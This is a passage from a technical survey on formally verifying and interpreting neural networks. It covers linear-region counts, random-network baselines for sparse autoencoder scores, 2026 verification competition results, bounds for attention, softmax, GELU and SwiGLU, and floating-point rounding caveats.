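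They connect this to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after fitting its training data. They saw the same late fall in density in convolutional image classifiers and in a 12-layer GPT-style model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare. In the Shakespeare model, the fall began before test accuracy peaked and continued while the model became more resistant to small adversarial changes in its token embeddings.

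This is better evidence for a link between regions and meaning than the small density difference in InceptionV1, at least for classifiers, where the decision boundary is a boundary between concepts. It also helps verification, because larger regions around the data mean fewer unstable units nearby, and an exact formula for one region covers more inputs.

The cause of the late fall in local complexity is less certain. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) relates it to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and reports that networks trained with more weight decay typically had lower local complexity. General pressure towards simpler functions may therefore explain some of the fall. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026) lists shifts in linear regions as one of several proposed explanations for grokking.

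Neither result makes an individual region a good explanation. Humayun and colleagues learn about training by counting switching units, without interpreting any region's formula. Such a count can show that boundaries have gathered around the line between two digits, but not which strokes the network uses to tell them apart.

### Applying the random-network test to directions

If random networks are a fair test for regions, they are also a fair test for directions. The usual evidence that sparse autoencoders find meaningful directions is an automated interpretability score. A language model describes a feature from text on which it is active, and a model then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which Sharkey co-authored, found that the directions learned by autoencoders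 consistently scored higher than the paper's baselines, especially in early layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. One copy kept the trained word embeddings, another randomised those too, and a third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a word piece.

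For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random models roughly as well as those of trained models. The scores separated trained from random models better at the smallest sizes, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

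They suspect that language itself is part of the explanation. Most words are rare, so the inputs already have a sparse structure that random layers can preserve. A feature active on only one word is easy to describe and predict, even if the network has computed nothing interesting. They also measured, as an entropy, how widely each feature's activity spread over different word pieces, and the results fit this explanation. In the trained model the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower, and most features responded to one or a few word pieces.

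Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score can't establish that the features reflect learned computation, though they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. Researchers still rely on these scores. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for the units of a language model with sparse activations, compared with 0.667 for a dense model of the same width and 0.5 for guessing. Heap and colleagues' standard would also call for the sparse model's score before training.

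The same doubt applies to Black and colleagues' clusters. They compared trained and untrained networks on boundary density and scaling, but took the clusters only from trained networks. A random transformer would probably also put "http" near "https" if its embeddings did, though the clusters for emotional states would be harder to get that way. Comparisons with random networks have therefore supported a modest claim about where region boundaries lie, but have undermined the standard score for directions as evidence for a more ambitious claim about meaning. That isn't enough to prefer regions, because the evidence that directions combine and keep their meaning across regions doesn't depend on the score.

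Sharkey has since worked on a different unit of explanation. AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations. The resulting components would be parts of the network's machinery rather than regions or directions in activation space.

A certificate of faithfulness isn't enough to pass the random-network test, whichever unit researchers choose. A bound on δ proves that an explanation matches a network, but a random network can have a faithful explanation too. The compact proofs in the last section differ because they prove accuracy on a task, which is low for a random network.

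## How large a network can be verified

In the 2026 verification competition, reported by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements in the benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It proved only 123 of 200 statements for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. People who disagree about how far proofs can scale can each cite one of these results, and judging which is the better guide requires knowing what makes a network hard to verify.

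### What the hardness results rule out

One of the competition's benchmarks shows why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Its 100 networks encode logic puzzles known as 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and a solution makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding the outputs of one such unit per clause gives the number of clauses that fail.

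A verifier works with continuous inputs, so the network must also reject values between 0 and 1. It can do this with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which on that range equals the smaller of x and 1 − x and so is zero only at 0 and 1. An input for which both totals are zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which almost no computer scientists expect to be possible.

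This worst-case result doesn't determine how hard trained networks are to verify. Even here, four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 puzzles within the time limit, although some puzzles had as many as 100 variables.

Counting linear regions is harder still. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such a puzzle. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region can be NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no fast method can approximate the number to within an exponential factor. These results matter most to people who want to explain a network by listing its regions, since a verifier can bound many regions at once without counting them.

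Certifying a circuit requires finding it first, which is another hard problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many versions of this search for multilayer perceptrons and found that most are intractable. Many remain intractable even when features such as circuit size are small, and approximate answers are often hard to find too. More modest searches are tractable, including one for a quasi-minimal circuit on a single input. Hadad and colleagues' greedy search avoids the hardest version by looking only for a locally minimal circuit, but it still calls a verifier at every step.

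### How many regions there are

The two units of the running example can show how depth multiplies regions. The network

$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)=|2x-1|$$

folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches each half over the whole interval. If the output goes through a second copy of g, each half is folded again, giving four pieces. After L copies there are $2^L$ pieces from only 2L units, so 20 layers and 40 units give over a million.

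Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used folds like these to prove that a network with $n_0$ inputs and L hidden layers of n units can have at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0}\right\rfloor^{n_0(L-1)}\sum_{j=0}^{n_0}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and six layers of 50 units, so a network of that shape could have over 2 × 10³¹ regions.

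Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer, because the folds have to line up for the number to grow this way. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random weights, the average number of activation patterns grows at most like

$$\frac{(T N)^{n_0}}{n_0!},$$

where N is the total number of units and T is a constant that doesn't depend on depth. They found similar numbers during training, even when the network had to memorise its data. For ACAS Xu, with T set to 1, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁰, and Hyperlyve found only 39,835 regions in one such network.

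The exponent in this formula is the number of inputs. A network with 300 units and 784 input pixels has more inputs than units, so Hanin and Rolnick can guarantee only the trivial limit of $2^{300}$. Their result is therefore encouraging for small controllers but not for networks that process images or text.

### The convex barrier

Most fast verifiers enclose each unit between lines instead of working through the network's linear regions. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that many verifiers, including CROWN, belong to one family that gives each unit its own convex enclosure. The tightest such enclosure of a ReLU is a triangle, so even with better lines or more computing power, no verifier in the family can give tighter bounds than a linear program with a triangle at every unit.

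Solving these linear programs for a range of image classifiers took more than 22 years of processor time and gave only slightly better results than the fast methods. A large gap remained between the perturbations that the linear programs could prove harmless and those that an attack could exploit.

Verifiers get past this barrier by analyzing units together, using case splits or the cutting planes that α,β-CROWN uses. Splitting is exact but can be slow, since 20 unavoidable splits can produce a million cases. The number of unstable units that need a split is therefore a better measure of difficulty than network size.

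### What the 2026 competition showed

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 94%, on a machine with a single graphics card. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
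| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
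| Traffic signs, binarised | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

The percentages aren't a fair comparison between kinds of network, because several benchmarks leave out easy problems. The CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer sets exclude images that plain CROWN can certify. The vision-transformer set also excludes images for which an attack succeeded, so nearly all of its unsolved problems could be true statements that no one has proved.

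The two vision transformers are small and simplified. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The specification lets each pixel value change by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, in about a second each. The benchmark's creators warn that it has so few problems with counterexamples that it may not catch tools that claim to prove false statements. ACT also lost points for ten wrong or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one is weak evidence until someone checks the proofs by another method.

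In the sentence classifiers, a large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with 128 hidden units then classifies the sentence using 30 of them. The verifier checks only this smaller network, so these results don't show that a large language model can be verified.

### Why parameter count misleads

The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs. A verifier can therefore cut the input set into a 100 × 100 grid and check each of the 10,000 boxes. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each input's range in half once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes. SobolBox, which searches for extreme outputs and cannot prove anything, also gave the right answer on all 32 lattice problems. It solved only 19% of the problems about sentences, where the networks have 30 inputs.

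More inputs also make more units unstable. Suppose a first-layer unit reads n inputs through weights of size 1/√n, and each input can change by up to ε. The number arriving at the unit can then change by up to

$$\varepsilon\cdot n\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\varepsilon\sqrt n.$$

With ε = 1/255, the unit's pre-activation can shift by up to about 0.009 with 5 inputs and 0.22 with 3,072. The unit is unstable if this shift can carry the pre-activation across zero, which is far more likely with 3,072 inputs. But if only one pixel can change, the shift is at most ε/√n, and almost every first-layer unit is stable.

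This helps explain the result for VGG-16. Its 18 specifications allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of them in under 27 seconds each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each. VGG-16 has more parameters than the smallest GPT-2, but these proofs aren't evidence that a verifier could handle GPT-2 with every word free to vary.

The size of the perturbation matters just as much. In the indoor benchmark, the classifier must recognise an object when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. Solving 99% of these problems with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters is an achievement, but a robot's camera moves much further than these problems allow.

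The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of unstable units. It rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but some units that were stable become unstable. For example, suppose a unit's input z always lies between 0 and 1, so the unit is stable and outputs z. Since every number is its positive part minus its negative part, one can replace the unit with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-z)+\tfrac12=z.$$

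Both new units are unstable. At z = 1/2, the triangle relaxation lets the first output up to 1/4 while the second outputs 0, so the bound on the total rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The function is unchanged but harder to verify. The two best tools still solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while PyRAT, which finished third overall, solved 78%.

### Attention and normalisation

The products inside attention scores and the softmax that follows them make transformers harder to verify. Three 2026 papers improve the bounds on these operations.

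Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start with the products. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and also at most k. An earlier verifier always used the same one of these two bounds. The smaller of the two is tighter, and it can be written with a ReLU:

$$qk\le\min(q,k)=q-\mathrm{ReLU}(q-k).$$

CROWN's lower line for a ReLU, with slope α between 0 and 1, then gives the linear bound (1 − α)q + αk. Although this part of the transformer contains no ReLU, the verifier can search for the best α at each product by gradient descent, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLU units.

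The tests covered ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, with up to six layers and a width of 512, and allowed the vector for one word to change. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the old one. With six layers, it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the old method did, and on the compact language model TinyBERT, up to about 2.7 times as large. The advantage grows with depth because each layer passes its approximation error to the next.

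Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found an exact solution to part of the softmax problem. Suppose the verifier knows a range for each of K scores and wants the smallest possible weighted average of K fixed values $c_j$. Writing $y_j$ for the exponential of each score, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

As any one $y_j$ increases with the others fixed, this ratio either never rises or never falls. The minimum therefore occurs with every $y_j$ at one end of its range. There are $2^K$ such combinations, but the one that gives the minimum assigns the smallest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest, so after sorting the values, only $K + 1$ combinations need to be checked.

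For instance, let the values be 0, 1 and 2, and let each $y_j$ lie between 1 and 2. With every $y_j$ at 1, the average is 1. Raising the $y_j$ to 2 one at a time, in order from the smallest value to the largest, gives averages of 0.75, 0.8 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.75.

In a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. When a complete block with attention and an MLP classified images of clothing, it rose from 5.6% to 14.0% for changes of up to 0.02.

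Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone. A tighter bound has to use how the scores vary together, or how they vary with the values they multiply. The low shares in the harder tests suggest that much of the remaining looseness comes from ignoring these relationships.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from complexity theory. If the attending word is fixed, the exact worst case for one attention head, including its softmax, can be computed in polynomial time. If that word can vary too, the attention scores contain products of two unknowns, and the problem is NP-hard even with only two words. It remains easy to solve exactly when the allowed word substitutions are listed, as in specifications about synonyms.

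Bounding these products separately loses the relationships between them. If one expression contains ab and another contains −ab, with a and b each between −ρ and ρ, their sum is always zero, but separate bounds allow it to reach 2ρ². Ataei's method keeps the products together in a matrix and bounds them jointly. The error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, while the head's output changes roughly in proportion to that size, so the bound is nearly exact for small perturbations.

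This bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of the smallest GPT-2, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. It certifies one head at a time, and the perturbation applies to the vectors after normalisation. It therefore improves one step of a proof about GPT-2, but the proof would still have to connect the layers.

Normalisation has received less attention, and many experiments avoid it. A small change to LayerNorm's input can change its output a lot when the standard deviation it divides by is close to zero. Ignoring its small stabilising constant, LayerNorm maps a vector with two coordinates to (1, −1) if the first is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is. Near the diagonal of the running example, a tiny change to the input can therefore reverse the result.

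The competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead, which divides by constants fixed during training and so adds no error to a linear bound. Liu and colleagues' standard models leave the variance out of the normalisation step. Both simplifications are reasonable for research, but they make the headline results less applicable to ordinary language models than the word "transformer" suggests.

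### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Like the set-based training of replacement networks, certified training adds a guaranteed bound to the loss. In certified training, the bound is on the classifier's worst-case error. The competition includes six image classifiers trained this way. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results for four of them, each tested on all 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

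| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Proofs cover two-thirds of all test images, far more than could be expected for an ordinary classifier. But accuracy is lower than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can exceed 95%, and the loss of accuracy grows quickly with the size of the allowed change.

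The wide network is more accurate than the standard network but has a lower certified accuracy. However, the verifier timed out on over twice as many of the wide network's images. If all of those images turned out to be safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against at most 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network could therefore be the more robust of the two, but the verifier is too slow to establish this.

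Another option is to train models with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The circuits for their test tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar ability, and people could often understand the individual connections. The three-connection circuit in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* suggests that a circuit with a few connections is much easier to verify than one with thousands.

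Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by removing parts of the model, but gave no proofs. They also found that sparser models are less capable, and that it is hard to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse training may well produce the first language model with a useful certified circuit, but that model would be much weaker than the ones people use.

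The most direct way to verify a larger network is to split the proof by layer. If each of 12 blocks needed a million cases, checking them separately would take 12 million cases, whereas a single search over every combination could need 10⁷². But a box between two layers bounds each coordinate separately, so it discards the relationships among them, and the boxes that Ladner and Althoff used for GPT-2 can't yet be joined into a proof for the whole network. Better bounds on attention, such as Ataei's, would help.

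AI is also making verifiers easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for incorrect answers. It beat several tools that research groups had developed over many years.

Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its authors think its branch-and-bound solver may be new. It solved fewer of the hardest problems than α,β-CROWN: 111 compared with 123 for the vision transformers, and 16 compared with 18 for VGG-16. So far, AI has done more to speed up building verifiers that reach the existing limits than to extend those limits. Faster development still matters, because a lack of engineering time is one reason that verifiers support few architectures and that few of them write checkable proofs.

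### Real arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

The first section's caveat about rounding applies to all these proofs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same terms in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

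Verifiers handle rounding in different ways. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their bound for real numbers, run most of their experiments in ordinary floating point, and use a slower version, which tracks rounding, for checks. Ataei adds a rounding allowance to each bound. PyRAT guarantees soundness under rounding on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics card, where verifiers get most of their speed.

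Verifiers sometimes claim to have proved properties that are false. To catch such errors, one competition benchmark includes counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN received one. In the long term, the organisers aim to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

One can treat the difference between the idealised network and the deployed program as another faithfulness gap δ. A label then holds in the deployed program if its proved lead is more than 2δ, by the transfer rule from the first section.

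When a network adds 3,072 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard worst-case bound on the rounding error is about 0.02% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, and later layers can magnify that error. Language models often use 16 bits or fewer, where a single rounding error can be thousands of times as large as in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof with a small margin could therefore be valid in exact arithmetic but not apply to the model people run.

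## What changes with GELU and SwiGLU

A verifier can split a ReLU unit at zero into two cases, and the unit is exactly linear in each. Most current language models have no such linear cases, because their MLPs use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU and often multiply two signals together, as in SwiGLU. They therefore have no linear regions that could serve as both explanation and proof. Verification is affected much less, because most of a verifier's speed comes from bounding each function above and below with straight lines, which also works for curves.

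### Which functions current models use

GELU and SiLU each multiply z by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with z:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z\,\sigma(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When z is large and positive, the factor is close to 1, so the output is close to z, and when z is large and negative, the output is close to 0. Both functions look like a ReLU with a rounded corner.

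SwiGLU uses SiLU as a gate. Each hidden unit computes two linear functions of the layer's input, u and v, and outputs

$$u\cdot\mathrm{SiLU}(v).$$

*Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely adopted gated activation, used in models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Gemma and T5 v1.1 instead use GeGLU, which has a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

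Some developers have started to change the gate. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used SwiGLU in a model it released in April, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026). The model card for its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and an activation called SiTU-GLU. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) gives the formula for one unit as

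$$\big[4\tanh(v/4)\,\sigma(v)\big]\cdot\big[25\tanh(u/25)\big].$$

For small u and v, this is almost the same as SwiGLU. The first bracket never exceeds 4 in absolute value and the second never exceeds 25, so the unit's output stays below 100 in absolute value.

Squared ReLU, which outputs ReLU(z)², is the closest activation to ReLU in recent large models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model with 31.6 billion parameters that uses it.

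### Smoothness and products

Smoothness and multiplication do separate damage. GELU is not linear on any interval, however short, so no set of inputs with any width shares one exact linear formula. One can still call a unit "on" when z is positive and use the ReLU formula as an approximation. The errors are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(z)=|z|\,\Phi(-|z|)\le 0.17,$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=|z|\,\sigma(-|z|)\le 0.28.$$

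The GELU error peaks when |z| is about 0.75, and the SiLU error peaks when |z| is about 1.28. Beyond those peaks both errors shrink, but the GELU error shrinks much faster. At z = 3, the GELU error is 0.004 and the SiLU error is 0.14.

With GELU in place of ReLU, the two units of the running example compute

$$y=\mathrm{GELU}(z)+\mathrm{GELU}(-z)=z\,(2\Phi(z)-1),\qquad z=x_1-x_2.$$

On the unit square, the true maximum of y is about 0.68, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we treat each unit as a ReLU with an error of up to 0.17 in either direction, y is within 0.34 of |z|, which certifies only that y is at most 1.34. GELU never exceeds ReLU, so we can drop the upward error and certify a bound of 1. This is still well above the true maximum, and tightening it further requires using the shape of the GELU curve.

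In a wide layer, these errors add up. GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units in each MLP, a figure given in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that every unit feeds one output coordinate through a weight of size 0.05. The worst-case error is then

$$3{,}072\times 0.05\times 0.17\approx 26.$$

If the weights had random signs, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would typically be below 0.5. But a short proof can't assume that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found the same problem with the noise in their attention scores.

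Multiplication removes piecewise linearity even if the gate is a ReLU. When v is positive, u·ReLU(v) is just u·v, the product of two linear functions of the input, so each piece is quadratic. Take two such units, one with u and v both equal to z and the other with both equal to −z. Their sum is

$$z\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+(-z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z^2.$$

The units still switch on and off at the diagonal, but the output is one smooth curve with no linear piece anywhere.

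In SwiGLU the two problems multiply each other. Replacing SiLU with ReLU causes an error of up to 0.28|u|, so one unit can be off by 2.8 when u is 10. Because u has no upper limit, no single number bounds the error for all inputs. Kimi K3's caps do set a fixed limit, but it is loose. Each of its experts (the separate MLPs that the model selects from) also has 3,072 hidden units, and with the same illustrative weights, the units' total output could reach 15,360.

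### What verifiers keep

None of these bad bounds comes from a method that a modern verifier would use. CROWN draws its lines around the actual curve, over the range of values that the unit can take. GELU is convex between −√2 and √2, so on [−1, 1] the straight line joining the ends of its graph lies above it and any tangent lies below it. In the running example this gives

$$y\;\le\;\left(\tfrac12 z+0.3413\right)+\left(-\tfrac12 z+0.3413\right)\approx 0.683,$$

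which is the exact maximum. The z terms cancel as they did for ReLU. The tangents at zero are z/2 and −z/2, and adding them gives the exact minimum, 0.

The lines also get tighter as the range shrinks. Over an interval of width w, the line joining the ends of GELU's graph is never more than about 0.1w² above the curve. If every unit in the illustrative layer has a range of width 0.1, the bound on the total error falls from 26 to about 0.15. The bound of 26 therefore comes from requiring ReLU regions, and a proof about a GELU network can avoid it.

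Something real is lost when the verifier has to split cases. The earlier example of a statement that needs a split was that v₁ − v₂ exceeds z by at most some limit, where v₁ and v₂ are the outputs of the two units. The true excess is 0 for ReLU and also for GELU. The best limits that lines can prove are as follows:

| | No split | Split at 0 | Four equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
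| GELU | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The bound for ReLU starts looser than the one for GELU but becomes exact after one split, while the GELU bound's error only approaches zero with further splits. A search with smooth units can in principle settle any statement that holds with some margin, because repeated splitting eventually makes the bounds tight enough. If a statement only just holds, the search may never finish. Wang and colleagues' proof that branch and bound always finishes with the right answer on ReLU networks therefore doesn't extend to smooth units.

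*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, the method α,β-CROWN now uses for such splits. Unlike a ReLU, which has one sensible place to split, a curve has many, so GenBaB looks for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It finds these points in advance for a fine grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table, which took 82 seconds to build for GELU. It then chooses which unit to split by estimating how much each choice would improve the final bound, reusing lines it has already computed to avoid a full recalculation.

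They tested it on small image classifiers trained to resist attacks, with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. For each network they took 100 images that plain CROWN couldn't certify and for which an attack had also failed. The numbers certified within five minutes each were:

| GELU network | No splitting | Splitting in the middle | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 units | 44 | 64 | 82 |
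| 4 layers of 200 units | 33 | 54 | 65 |
| 4 layers of 500 units | 27 | 39 | 39 |

(The middle column also uses an older rule for choosing the unit.) Splitting works without piecewise linearity. With the same rule for choosing the unit, well-chosen split points raised the counts from 74 to 82, from 59 to 65 and from 36 to 39. On the widest network, though, GenBaB as a whole did no better than the simpler method. The benefit of splitting also depends on the size of the input set. When the allowed change rose to 8/255, GenBaB certified 35 images on the smallest network, one more than the verifier did without splitting.

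A second experiment suggests that ReLUs are still valuable in models that have them. Shi and colleagues tested the verifier on four small vision transformers, which contain products, divisions and exponentials as well as ReLU MLPs. Of 300 problems, it solved 22 without splitting, 235 when it split only the ReLUs, and 242 when it could split everything. The other functions may be harder to bound, but nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs, which are exactly linear in each of their two cases.

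For SwiGLU, a verifier also needs bounds on products. Write h for SiLU(v), and suppose u lies between u₁ and u₂, and h between h₁ and h₂. Then u − u₁ and h₂ − h are both at least zero, so their product is too, and rearranging gives

$$u\,h\;\le\;h_2\,u+u_1\,h-u_1h_2.$$

The right-hand side is linear in u and h. The other pair of limits gives a second upper bound, and two lower bounds follow in the same way. Shi and colleagues let the verifier search for the best weighted average of each pair of bounds, much as Liu and colleagues do for the products in attention.

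The error in such a bound is at most the width of u's range times the width of h's, however large u is. Suppose u lies between 9.95 and 10.05 and v between 1.25 and 1.35. The product bound is off by at most about 0.01, and the line over SiLU adds about 0.003, whereas approximating the gate by a ReLU would give an error of 2.8. The growth of the error with |u| therefore does not rule out verification. Verification is difficult mainly because both ranges widen in deeper layers and the bound does not account for any relationship between u and h. For example, if u and h both equal z, with z between −1 and 1, the lower bound on their product z² is −1 instead of 0.

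Proof checking becomes harder too. The lines that bound GELU are linear inequalities, so the multipliers of Farkas' lemma still apply once a checker has confirmed that each line lies above or below the curve as claimed. Because Φ has no exact formula in rational arithmetic, the checker would need a separately proved bound on Φ to confirm this.

### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, offer a way to keep the idea of a region in a smooth network. A ReLU chooses between two linear pieces, 0 and z, and always takes the larger. They treat the two pieces as clusters in a statistical model of the layer's input, so that ReLU amounts to picking the likelier cluster. If the unit instead uses the probability of each, the probability of "on" is

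$$\frac{e^z}{e^z+e^0}=\sigma(z),$$

and the average of the two pieces is σ(z)·z + (1 − σ(z))·0, which is SiLU. This also records something that a hard choice discards, namely how far the input is from the boundary.

In the running example with SiLU, consider the input (0.9, 0.2), where z = 0.7. Each unit is in its likelier state with probability 0.67, and treating the units independently gives every pattern a weight:

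| Pattern | Weight | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.45 | z |
| 0, 1 | 0.11 | −z |
| 1, 1 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.235, exactly what the two SiLU units output. The pattern 1, 1 contributes to this average, although no input to the ReLU network produces it.

This elegantly explains where SiLU comes from, but it explains a particular model less well than the hard version does. In a layer of 3,072 units, if each unit had a 0.9 probability of being in its more likely state, the most likely pattern would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴¹. Its formula would cover almost none of the mixture, and the full mixture would have too many patterns for anyone to read. The averaging also happens one layer at a time. Each layer passes on the average rather than the output of a single pattern, so pattern weights don't simply multiply across layers.

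### Linear maps that hold at one input

A more recent paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), recovers a linear formula for an entire language model. In many transformers, each nonlinear step multiplies a linear signal by a factor that depends on the input. For a given text, Golden records these factors and holds them fixed. They are the SiLU gate in SwiGLU, the softmax weights in attention, and the number that the layer divides by in normalisation. The remaining computation is linear and gives one matrix for each word piece in the input. Multiplying these matrices by the corresponding input vectors and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector.

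The reconstruction has a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision. It works for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and other families, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The matrices have a few dominant directions, which often correspond to recognisable words. For example, Llama 3.2 3B continues the text "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The leading output directions correspond to words including "most" and "one", and the input directions to words including "bridge" and "Marin".

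Golden states clearly that the map holds only at the input for which it was computed. The running example shows how quickly it fails elsewhere. With GELU units at z = 0.7, the frozen factors combine to give

$$y=0.516\,z,$$

which is exactly right at that point. If z rises to 0.8, the network's output grows by 0.100 and the map's by only 0.052, because the map ignores the way the factors themselves change. If the inputs swap places, the network still outputs 0.36 and the map gives −0.36. The formula for a linear region has neither fault, since its coefficients are the network's true slopes and they stay the same up to the boundary.

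Exactness at one input is in fact no evidence about any other. For any non-zero input x* and any output y*, the matrix

$$\frac{y^*\,(x^*)^{\mathsf T}}{x^*\cdot x^*}$$

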